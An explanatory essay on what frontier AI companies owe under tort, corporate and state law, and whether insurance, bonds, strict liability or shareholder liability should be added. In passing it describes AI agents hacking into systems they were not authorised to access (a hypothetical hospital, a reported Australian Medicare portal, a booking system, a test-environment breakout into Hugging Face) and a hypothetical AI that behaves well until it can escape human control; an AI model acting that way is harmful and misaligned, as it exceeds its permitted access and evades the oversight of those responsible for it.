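# Special Financial Requirements for Frontier AI Companies and the Evidence Needed to Justify Them

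## What AI companies already owe under ordinary law

Frontier AI companies, or frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the best-known American ones. Like other companies, they are liable for harm they wrongfully cause, and their shareholders have limited liability, meaning shareholders can lose their investment but do not owe the company's debts. Some lawyers and legislators want to impose more on these companies: liability without proof of fault, punitive damages, compulsory insurance, bonds, or payments into a shared compensation pool. Others respond that general law already gives victims a remedy and that AI has not so far caused mass deaths. The two sides disagree about whether this industry should carry special financial obligations, and how much proof of harm should come first. Both questions depend on what the companies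 already owe, because each proposal would add to ordinary law.

### The company, its owners and its directors

The law treats a company as a person separate from its owners. If a court orders a company with $500 million in assets to pay $2 billion, the claimants can take the $500 million and the shares become worthless, but nobody can collect the remaining $1.5 billion from the shareholders. This rule lets people invest in businesses they do not run, but it also leaves the people harmed to bear any loss the company cannot pay.

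American courts occasionally disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. The claimant generally has to show that the owners ran the company as an extension of themselves, for instance by mixing its money with theirs or leaving it almost without capital, and that respecting the separation would lead to fraud or injustice. Such claims succeed mainly against the owners of small private companies and against parent companies, and hardly ever against the scattered shareholders of a large company. But in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent company is not liable for a subsidiary's pollution merely because it owns and controls the subsidiary, though it is liable if it ran the polluting plant itself. By the same reasoning, a person harmed by an AI subsidiary's model would probably have to show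 that the parent's own people ran the testing or the release.

Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, so someone the company injures cannot sue them for managing it badly, though a director who personally commits or orders a wrongful act is liable. Shareholders can sue in the company's name when directors make no good-faith effort to monitor a central safety risk, but any money recovered goes to the company, not to the people it injured. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed such a suit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh the interests of people the business affects, but Delaware's statute gives those people no right to enforce that duty.

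### An agent breaks into a hospital

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to take actions, such as running code or logging in to websites, with little supervision. Suppose a logistics firm uses an agent to find delivery data, and the agent breaks into the computers of a hospital that has never dealt with the firm or the model's developer. The hospital loses $40 million in cancelled operations and repairs, and a delay in treatment injures one patient. This example is hypothetical, but Smalley and Greig (2026) report a real breach in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. OpenAI's agents entered an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, according to the report. They did not reach individuals' medical records, and the government learned of the breach almost three months later.

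Hacking law fits this case badly. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, requires proof that the defendant knew the access was unauthorised, and no human at the company directed the agents to break in. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the reports on OpenAI's incidents would read like an indictment with a confession inside it if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's computer-crime cybersecurity unit, would not look to the statute as it stands. Law firms point out in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* that no court has yet decided how to find intent when a program causes the intrusion. The hospital's more likely claim is negligence, which doesn't require intent. The hospital would have to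 show that each of four things is more likely than not.

The developer must have owed the hospital a duty of reasonable care. American courts usually find such a duty where a defendant's conduct creates a foreseeable risk of physical harm to others. A developer could reply that nobody foresaw an agent committing a break-in while carrying out a task, but that reply gets weaker with each incident. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the company with the first break-in could claim ignorance. Kajunju was discussing the knowledge that criminal law requires, whereas negligence requires only that the company should have known.

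**Breach.** The developer must have taken less care than was reasonable, and following the industry's habits is no complete defence. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat negligent for lacking a working radio receiver, although most tugs went without one, because a radio cost little beside the cargo it could save. The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later put the comparison as a formula. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

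*B* < *P* × *L*

If requiring human approval before an agent uses unfamiliar login details would cost $200,000 and remove a 1 per cent chance of a $40 million loss, leaving the precaution out is negligent, because the expected loss is $400,000. But nobody has a good figure for *P*, the probability of the loss, so courts lean on other evidence of what careful companies do. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, can already serve as that evidence. The law professor Ryan Calo is more guarded in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), saying that negligence in testing, release or monitoring is hard to prove while norms of AI safety are still forming. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies toward better controls, as it has in computer security.

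**Causation.** The developer's carelessness must have caused the break-in, and the connection must be close enough for a court to hold the developer responsible. Much of the evidence is in the developer's own logs and in a model that even its makers only partly understand. Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that courts can often decide without examining the model's inner workings. When a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from the event itself. A court could draw a similar inference when an agent is inside a hospital's network without permission, but the inference would be weaker because the user's instructions or someone else's software may have caused the break-in.

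**Damage.** The patient has an ordinary claim for bodily injury. The hospital may be unable to recover its own financial losses, because many states do not allow negligence claims for such losses unless the claimant was also injured or its property damaged. The hospital would argue that its corrupted files are damaged property, but courts have disagreed on whether they are. Where an agent enters a system, reads little and leaves, as in Australia, there may be almost nothing to compensate beyond the cost of investigating.

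Some scholars doubt that negligence law can handle autonomous software at all. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) traces this doubt to "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive. Judges so far seem not to share that assumption. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* cites a July 2026 study of 559 federal court opinions in which AI figured in the parties' arguments. The study found that the courts had relied mainly on existing law. The opinions show that judges will apply old rules to AI, but they are weaker evidence of how a claim like the hospital's would end.

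### Is a model a product?

The hospital and its patient could also sue under product liability law. The seller of a defective product is liable to the people it injures, whether or not they bought it. For a manufacturing flaw, such as one bad bottle in a batch, liability is strict, meaning the seller pays even if it took every reasonable care. A complaint about a model would normally concern its design, and for design defects most states ask whether a safer alternative was feasible at reasonable cost, which is close to a negligence test. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Agentic AI Part II* lists the arguments a claimant might use: the agent lacked adequate guardrails, could take high-stakes actions without human approval, or was released without being tested for foreseeable misuse.

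All this assumes that the model is a product, which American law has not settled. Product liability doctrine developed around tangible goods, while a model is software, often used as an online service, and much of its output is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, but only over defects in the app, not the ideas expressed in it. An agent's break-in looks more like a defect than an idea, so that distinction might help the hospital, but other courts are free to reject it. Senators Durbin and Hawley proposed in 2025 to classify AI systems as products by federal statute. A European Union directive already classifies software as a product, and it applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. It compensates only natural persons, so in Europe the patient could use it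 but the hospital could not.

### Dividing the blame

Axios describes an Australian case in which a user asked an agent to get a place in a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The user probably did not want the hack, and the developer, though it built a system capable of hacking, did not ask for one either. A cloud provider and a company that adapted the model may also be involved. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others hold that existing liability law would work better than new rules, but Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents determine which of these parties pays.

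How a state divides liability among defendants can greatly affect how much the victim recovers. Suppose a jury puts 50 per cent of the fault on the developer, 30 per cent on the logistics firm and 20 per cent on the hospital, which had neglected its security updates. The hospital bears $8 million of its $40 million loss. In some states each defendant pays only its own share, so the developer owes $20 million and the firm $12 million. If the firm has only $2 million, the hospital loses another $10 million. In states that keep joint and several liability, the hospital can collect the whole $32 million from the developer, which must then pursue the firm for its share.

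The Independent Tribune reports that under California's Assembly Bill 316, a defendant that developed or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by blaming the technology itself, but may still argue that its conduct did not cause the injury or that others share responsibility.

### The state transparency laws

Three states have passed laws specifically for frontier developers. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, though Illinois postpones its main duties until 2028. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they reserve the heaviest duties for developers that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments, and report critical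 safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Only Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. California's maximum is $1 million per violation; New York and Illinois allow $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue and $3 million about 0.6 per cent. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would take in $1 million in under an hour. California legislators cut their state's maximum from $10 million, according to the Legislature's bill analysis, and New York legislators cut theirs from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York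 Amends the RAISE Act*.

SB 53 fines developers for breaking its rules, whether or not harm results. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, write that the law limits penalties to $1 million for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The statute's wording, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is narrower. A developer owes a fine for failing to publish or report, for making misleading statements, or for departing from its own framework. A developer that meets all these requirements owes no fine under the statute, even if it causes a disaster. The cap does not limit damages, because SB 53 preserves remedies under other law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence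 Safety Measures Act* have the same saving clause.

These statutes change little for the hospital. Only the state attorney general can seek the fines, and none of the money compensates victims. The developer would probably have to report the break-in, since the definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a model that causes bodily injury. If the patient had not been hurt, a $40 million loss alone would not have triggered a report. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, states that OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose its own agents' break-ins. The published frameworks may be more useful in court than the fines, because a claimant can use a developer's failure to follow its own safety rules as evidence of breach.

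### What lawmakers could add

None of the three statutes makes a developer carry insurance or set money aside for victims. The possible additions differ mainly in when developers pay. Strict liability and punitive damages apply after harm, while insurance, bonds, pools and levies can all require payment beforehand. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Jack Nelson, a software company's lawyer and security chief, compared AI developers to a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The common law is stricter than that comparison implies, since the owner is liable for injuries even if the cage was locked. Calo thinks courts are unlikely to extend that rule to AI makers if they see AI as socially useful, so strict liability would probably need legislation. Courts can already award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. *The limits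 of liability* (Weil, 2024) proposes also applying them to near misses, cases of modest harm that could easily have been enormous.

| Measure | Who pays | When | Is anything paid if no harm occurs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The developer, without proof of carelessness | After a judgment or settlement | No |
| Punitive damages | The developer, on top of the victim's loss | After a judgment | No; even Weil's near-miss version needs some actual harm |
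| Compulsory insurance | The developer pays premiums; the insurer pays claims up to the policy limit | Premiums in advance, claims after harm | Yes, the premiums |
| Surety bond | The developer pays a fee; the surety pays victims if the developer does not, then reclaims the money from it | Fee in advance, claims after default | Yes, the fee |
| Catastrophe bond | The developer or a public body pays investors a return; the investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens | Return during the bond's life, payout after the disaster | Yes, the investors' return |
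| Industry pool | All member companies | In advance, or on demand after a disaster, depending on the design | Only if members contribute in advance |
| Levy | Every company the law covers, to the state or a public fund | At regular intervals | Yes; New York and Illinois already provide for small charges to cover administration |

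## When the harm exceeds what the company can pay

Damages deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. A company with $500 million in assets loses everything whether a court orders it to pay $2 billion or $20 billion, so its owners have no financial reason to prefer the smaller disaster. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, even if it could pay a good part of the award. Many arguments for making frontier developers carry insurance or post bonds start from this problem. Whether the problem applies to a particular developer depends on how much it could pay, which differs greatly between Google and a young laboratory that loses money every month.

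### Shavell's model

The economist Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how limited assets change a company's behaviour. The company chooses how much to spend on care, *x*. More care makes an accident less likely, so the probability *p*(*x*) falls as *x* rises, though each further dollar helps less. An accident causes a loss of *L*. Society does best if the company picks the *x* that makes this total as small as possible:

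*x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*

Now suppose the company is strictly liable but has assets of only *y*, which is less than *L*. It can never pay more than *y*, so if it goes by average outcomes, it minimises a different total:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *y*

Since *y* is smaller than *L*, the company takes less care than it should. The fewer assets it has, the less care it takes, and below a certain level it takes none. It also enters businesses it should stay out of. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it can lose only the $100 million.

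The problem is smaller under negligence, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing if harm occurs. Under strict liability, care only makes a payment less likely. Shavell shows that a negligence rule can therefore lead a company to take the right level of care even if it could not pay for the whole loss and would take too little care under strict liability.

Shavell made several simplifying assumptions to get these results. The loss has one fixed size, and care affects only its likelihood. Victims cannot protect themselves, and courts always know how careful the company was. Care takes effort, not money, and the owners think only about their present wealth. At least one of the results depends on these assumptions. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that if care costs money, strict liability produces more care than negligence, the reverse of Shavell's ranking. Money that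 a strictly liable company spends on care might otherwise have gone to its victims, so care is cheaper for it. But Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that this discount shrinks as the accident becomes less likely, so it matters little for rare catastrophes.

### A $60 million precaution

Consider a hypothetical developer that is strictly liable and has $10 billion in assets. Each year there is a 1 per cent chance that its model causes a $100 billion loss. A precaution costing $60 million would cut the chance to 0.5 per cent. Society's expected loss would fall from $1 billion to $500 million, so the precaution saves $500 million and is plainly worth buying. The developer's own expected payment, however, would fall only from $100 million to $50 million. It would be spending $60 million to save $50 million, so it declines. It would need more than $12 billion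 in assets before the precaution paid for itself. (Counting the $60 million as money that victims could no longer collect adds only $300,000 to the saving.)

Negligence law might still lead the developer to take the precaution. Under Learned Hand's formula, omitting it is negligent because its $60 million cost is far less than $500 million. If taking the precaution frees the developer from all liability, the developer saves the whole $100 million and so takes it. This works only if the court can identify the precaution and estimate what it would have achieved, which is hard with a frontier model. The court must also hold a careless developer liable for every disaster, including the half that the precaution would not have prevented. If the developer escapes liability for that half, its saving drops to $50 million and it again declines the precaution.

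Compulsory insurance changes the developer's incentives more reliably, provided the insurer can see what the developer is doing. Suppose the law requires cover for the full $100 billion and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss. The premium is $1 billion a year without the precaution and $500 million with it. Spending $60 million on the precaution now saves the developer $500 million in premiums, the same amount by which it reduces society's expected loss.

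Full cover also affects whether the developer goes ahead with a project. Without insurance, the risk costs the developer $100 million a year, so it would go ahead with a project that earned $300 million. With insurance, premiums and precautions would cost at least $560 million, so it would drop the project. Dropping it is the right decision because the project would cost society more than it earned.

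The developer would not buy this cover voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would go toward losses that would otherwise fall on victims. In Shavell's example, the share is seven-tenths for someone with $30,000 in assets who insures against a $100,000 claim.

If the insurer cannot observe the precaution, the premium is the same with or without it, and full cover weakens the developer's incentive to take it. An uninsured developer would spend $40 million on a precaution that saved it $50 million, but a fully insured one would save nothing and so would not buy it. Shavell proves more generally that a company with compulsory full cover takes no care at all if its insurer cannot observe care, which is the most extreme form of moral hazard.

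A legislature could instead require developers to own enough to pay for a disaster. Shavell warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that such a rule may undesirably exclude companies with low assets. In the example, it would exclude every developer with less than $100 billion, including those that could easily afford a $500 million premium. Nobody sells a $100 billion liability policy, but a smaller one might be enough. With $20 billion of cover, the precaution would reduce the premium from $200 million to $100 million and so pay for itself.

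### Should the shareholders pay the rest?

In the example, a disaster leaves $90 billion unpaid, and the shareholders owe none of it. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), the law professors Hansmann and Kraakman argued that shareholders should pay what the company cannot, in proportion to the shares they own. Someone who owned 1 per cent of the developer would owe $900 million. Shareholders would keep limited liability towards lenders and other business partners, who, unlike most people the company injures, agree to deal with it and can charge for the risk.

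Hansmann and Kraakman wanted share prices to reflect the harm a company might do. Investors would pay less for shares that could make them liable for large sums, so dangerous companies would find it harder to raise money and would have a reason to become safer. To stop investors from avoiding liability by selling their shares after a disaster, liability would fall on whoever owned the shares when victims filed their claims, or when managers learned that claims were highly likely, if that was earlier.

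Proportional liability mostly avoids the usual objection to such a rule, which was that it would wreck the stock market. If any shareholder could owe the whole debt, rich investors would avoid risky companies, and the same share would be worth different amounts to different people. Hansmann and Kraakman calculated that a small investor with $5,000 in one company might lose $25,000 in a very bad case, where damages were about five times the company's value. They thought damages were unlikely to go much higher, but damages from a catastrophe caused by AI could.

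Later critics focused on enforcement. Joseph Grundfest, another law professor, argued that shares in dangerous companies would end up with investors, especially foreign ones, whom American courts could not reach. Companies could also raise money through convertible bonds and similar securities that carry no liability, and small shareholders would owe too little to be worth pursuing. Hansmann and Kraakman (1992), in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?*, answered that courts could treat disguised shares as shares and that Congress could make collection cheaper. They admitted that foreign shareholders were the hardest case. They suggested, among other things, requiring that perhaps 60 per cent of the shareholders in a risky industry's companies be within reach of American courts, unless a company bought a large amount of insurance.

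Others reply that the problem is mostly theoretical, because large companies rarely leave their victims unpaid. Hansmann and Kraakman accepted that injury claims had bankrupted few listed companies, but thought the low number was misleading because victims settle for less when they know the company cannot pay more. They also cited the asbestos maker Johns-Manville, whose bankruptcy put $1.7 billion into a trust for victims. The trust ran out of money after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims.

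Grundfest's objection is weaker for stand-alone AI laboratories than for most companies, because some of their largest investors are easy to find. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Gulf state funds have also invested, though an American court would have more trouble collecting from them. The evidence never settled the general question. Hansmann and Kraakman regretted the lack of detailed data but insisted that defenders of limited liability should have to justify it. American law has not adopted the shareholder liability they proposed, so compensation still has to come from the company or its insurer.

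Hansmann and Kraakman considered compulsory insurance a second-best solution. A regulator has to choose the amount, and any single figure will be too low for some companies and too high for others. Taxi companies, for instance, carried the legal minimum, which covered a small fraction of the loss from a serious crash. Shareholders who own shares in many companies may also bear a rare, enormous loss more cheaply than an insurer can. Even so, Hansmann and Kraakman supported minimum insurance in industries that attract owners with little to lose.

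### Could frontier developers pay?

Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, asks whether frontier developers could pay about $20 billion, roughly the most liability cover any company can buy. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and a few companies hold several. The developers' existing insurance would add little after a catastrophe because it almost certainly excludes losses such as the failure of critical infrastructure.

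According to Trout, a $20 billion judgment would hurt Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon but clearly would not bankrupt them. In mid-2025, each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars and a market value in the trillions. In the worked example, a company of that size would expect to pay the full $100 billion, so it would buy the precaution without any special law.

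This assumes that the court holds the rich company itself liable. If a parent company puts its AI work in a thinly funded subsidiary, victims may be unable to collect from the parent, as the *Bestfoods* decision shows. Hansmann and Kraakman describe tobacco and hazardous-waste companies using subsidiaries to avoid liability in this way.

By contrast, the wealth of stand-alone laboratories consists mostly of software, reputation and skilled staff, which are hard to sell after a disaster. Employees can leave for a competitor because California does not enforce noncompete agreements. Trout concluded that having to pay $20 billion would probably bankrupt most of the smaller laboratories. Trout considered Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion, a possible exception because it might raise the money from investors. Anthropic has since raised money at several times that valuation. Trout thought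 xAI was safer from bankruptcy because of its expensive computing hardware and the wealth of its founder, Elon Musk. But Musk would have had no duty to pay its debts, and xAI has since merged with his rocket company, SpaceX.

Trout was unsure about OpenAI, and its finances have changed a lot since. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) shows revenue rising from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Sales were running at about $50 billion a year by the end of November but had not grown in two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

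At that pace, $20 billion is less than five months' revenue, but OpenAI spends more than it earns, so it has no surplus to pay it from. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) gives unverified figures of $45 billion in cash burned during 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. It also mentions a plan to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. To pay the judgment, OpenAI would have to raise another $20 billion on top of that. This is only 1.6 per cent of the target valuation, so in ordinary times it could probably find the money. After a disaster, however, investors would have no legal obligation to fund a company that faced further claims and still could not cover its running costs.

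For a loss of around $20 billion, the risk that a company couldn't pay is a good reason to require financial assurance from smaller laboratories, an uncertain one for OpenAI, and almost no reason for Google or Meta. A rule that covers the largest companies needs a different justification, unless legislators are planning for much larger losses.

Trout thinks there are other justifications, including the race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that benefits competitors as much as the company paying for it. Trout used to treat judgment-proofness as the industry's main problem but now considers these at least as important. The argument rests partly on Trout's guess that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not run OpenAI and xAI much differently if the companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents.

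That may well be right about the chief executives, but it is a guess. A cash reserve is also a poor substitute for insurance, because owners lose the reserve only if a disaster happens, while a premium is due every year and can fall when the company takes more care. The $100 million saved on a $20 billion policy would pay for the $60 million precaution, but it would be only about 0.2 per cent of the cash OpenAI reportedly burned in 2026, too little to change how fast the company builds its next model.

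### What the owners already stand to lose

Shavell assumed that owners think only about their present wealth, but that assumption fits AI companies badly. A company may be worth many times its assets because investors expect large profits later. Founders and employees often have most of their wealth in its shares. If a disaster would destroy the value of those shares, they already have a strong reason to prevent the disaster.

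The result of the worked example changes greatly if the developer's shares are worth $1.25 trillion. If the developer could sell new shares to pay the $100 billion, its existing owners would bear the entire loss, and the precaution would save them $500 million, the same amount it saves society. If the disaster instead ended the business, the owners would lose the full $1.25 trillion, and halving a 1 per cent risk of that loss would be worth $6.25 billion to them. On these figures, the possible loss of share value is a stronger deterrent than any policy an insurer would sell.

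This loss also has a ceiling, though a much higher one. Once a disaster has wiped out the shares, the owners lose nothing more if it gets worse. A safeguard that kept the damage to $2 trillion instead of $10 trillion would spare the public $8 trillion but save the owners nothing. The deterrent also weakens when the company is doing badly, because owners of nearly worthless shares have little to lose and some reason to gamble.

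Valuable shares can also give owners a reason to hurry. Investors value a company at $1.25 trillion because they expect it to stay near the front of the field, and a precaution that delays a release may threaten that position. If the delay cut the valuation by 1 per cent, the owners would lose $12.5 billion, twice what the precaution was worth to them even on the assumption that a disaster would end the business. Owners could therefore have reason to adopt cheap safeguards but skip those that delay a release.

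Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, distinguishes two problems caused by judgment-proofness: companies take too little care, and victims go without compensation. Owners' fear of losing their shares may lead companies to take more care, but it does not help compensate victims. When investors stop expecting future profits, the share value based on those profits disappears, so a court cannot seize it.

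### Losses that no court could collect

Friedman uses two past disasters to indicate how large the losses might be. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and Covid cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. The table compares what victims could collect from two hypothetical companies, assuming each can pay out everything it has.

| Size of the loss | Paid by a laboratory with $10 billion | Paid by a large company with $300 billion | Could a court still collect? |
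|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 50 per cent | All of it | Yes |
| $125 billion, as in Hurricane Katrina | 8 per cent | All of it | Yes |
| $16 trillion, as in Covid | Less than 0.1 per cent | About 2 per cent | Yes, but it would find little to collect |
| Human extinction, or the collapse of the legal system | Nothing | Nothing | No |

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil makes a similar point about deaths. An AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any insurance, since even at $1 million per death the damages would total $1 trillion. Courts could still hear the claims and divide up what the company owned. After human extinction, there would be nobody left to sue, and a smaller catastrophe might still leave the country without working courts. Weil calls both kinds of loss uninsurable, but they need different remedies.

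Insurance, a bond, an industry pool or a contribution from shareholders would increase what victims receive when a loss would only bankrupt the company. Whoever provided the money would also have a reason to insist that the company take more care. The extra money may still cover only a small part of the loss. For example, a $20 billion policy would cover about an eighth of 1 per cent of a loss the size of Covid's.

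A promise to pay for harm afterwards is worthless if the harm leaves no court able to collect. The prospect of damages for such a loss cannot deter it, even under strict liability with unlimited shareholder liability. Charging the company beforehand or forbidding it to proceed still can. Trout has proposed that the government charge developers risk-based premiums for disasters that private insurers will not cover. For extinction, this would effectively be a tax, since nobody would receive a payout. Weil would instead collect punitive damages for near misses, while courts still exist to award them. Both plans require someone to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened.

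Trout also expects precautions against ordinary catastrophes to reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that the two risks are correlated. A developer that secured its model against theft to get cheaper insurance for cyberattacks would also keep it from people who wanted to design a pathogen. This would not work for every danger. Weil describes an AI system that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. Such a system might cause no smaller accidents first, so an insurer that based premiums on past claims would charge the developer very little.

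## Special liability rules for frontier developers

To win damages under ordinary law, the hospital in the earlier example would have to prove that the developer was careless, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Under strict liability, the hospital would not have to prove carelessness. The common law already applies strict liability to a few activities that lawyers call abnormally dangerous (ultra-hazardous in older cases), such as blasting and storing explosives. A court could add frontier AI to this group without a new statute, but several bills would impose strict liability without waiting for a court to act.

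### What makes an activity abnormally dangerous

The doctrine goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which the House of Lords held a mill owner liable after water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. American judges usually take their test from one of two Restatements of Torts, which are non-binding summaries of the common law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers.

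The Second Restatement, from the 1970s, gives the judge six factors to weigh. Three concern the danger: how likely the activity is to cause harm, how great the harm would be, and whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk. The others are how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its value to the community outweighs its dangers. The Third Restatement requires only that the activity create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common usage.

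A small probability can satisfy either version if the possible harm is large enough, as in the Second Restatement's example of a nuclear explosion. A claimant would argue that the same is true of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer would answer that nobody has measured the probability, that AI has not so far caused mass deaths, and that courts have mostly added activities to the group after a record of accidents.

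Showing that care could not eliminate the risk is harder for the claimant than it looks. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability because careful maintenance and inspection could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough. A developer could make the same argument about the hospital break-in, which a $200,000 approval step might have stopped. The developer could add that, under the Third Restatement, the risk is judged as if everyone had taken care, including the hospital, which had neglected its security updates. The claimant's argument is stronger where no known precaution works, for example if a model behaves well in every test and then acts differently once in use.

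Whether an activity is in common usage depends on how the court describes it. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, but more than a billion people use AI. The Third Restatement treats electricity transmission as common, even though few companies do it, because the wires run everywhere. Developers would compare themselves to the electricity company, while claimants would compare them to the few firms that blast rock.

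The location factor suits reservoirs and dynamite better than software. A claimant might argue that a network with a route to the internet is the wrong place to test a model's hacking skills, but the factor would probably count for little. The value factor would count for more, and it favours developers. Calo doubts that courts would extend strict liability to a technology they consider useful. That doubt fits the Second Restatement better than the Third, which no longer includes value as a factor, so the same claim might succeed in one state and fail in another.

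Another obstacle, separate from the listed factors, is that the doctrine applies to whoever carries on the activity, and courts have generally refused to extend it to companies that only make or sell something dangerous. They have rejected such claims against handgun manufacturers, for instance, because the danger came from shooting the guns, not making them. A developer that runs a model on its own servers is closer to a blasting company than to a gun maker, since it keeps control while customers use the model, while one that publishes a model for anyone to download is closer to the gun maker.

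Accidents during testing avoid this obstacle. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and breached the production systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company. No customer was involved. The common-usage argument is also weak, because hardly anyone tests models of this kind. But a court that followed Posner might say that better containment would have prevented the breach.

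Even a claimant who wins on all these points can recover only for the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened mother mink on a nearby farm, and they killed their young. Washington's supreme court refused to apply strict liability because blasting is dangerous for other reasons. Similarly, a court that considered frontier models abnormally dangerous because of biological weapons could refuse to apply strict liability to a cyberattack on a hospital. A court would probably not apply the doctrine to frontier AI today, except perhaps after a disaster.

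### The ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, wants legislatures to decide the matter in advance. Its model state bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so no judge would have to weigh the factors. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) justifies this partly by the difficulty of proving carelessness when design and safety decisions are hidden inside a few laboratories. This is a good reason not to require proof of carelessness, but the bill still requires proof that a model caused the harm, and much of that evidence is in the same laboratories.

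The bill applies only to catastrophic harm, which means at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The deaths and injuries can come from one event or add up over 12 months across all of a developer's models. A hundred unrelated deaths in a year could therefore count, and one family's right to sue under the act might depend on how many others had died. The hospital's $40 million loss would fall below the property threshold, so the hospital would have to argue that its shutdown disrupted critical infrastructure.

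**Who is covered.** A frontier developer is a company that has done a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and that develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The bill applies the computing threshold to the company, so a smaller model from the same company could also qualify if it handled at least two kinds of intellectual task and was capable of causing a catastrophe. That capability would be easy to show after the model had caused one. The institute's summary differs from the bill by applying the threshold to the model. The definition extends to a parent company that manages the AI work day to day, but not to passive investors, lenders or ordinary board members. Including parent companies would help victims less than it seems to, because a parent that ran the work itself might already be liable under the reasoning in *Bestfoods*.

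If several frontier developers contributed to a model, they are jointly and severally liable, so victims can collect the full damages from any of them. Suppose one company trains a base model, another trains it further to work as an agent, and the agent causes $5 billion in damage. A court attributes 30 per cent of the damage to the first company and 70 per cent to the second. Victims could collect the full $5 billion from the first company, which could then claim $3.5 billion from the second. If the second had only $500 million, the first would end up paying $4.5 billion for damage caused mostly by the second. That risk would give the first company a strong reason to check who adapts its models. If the second company had never carried out a training run above the threshold, it would owe nothing under the act.

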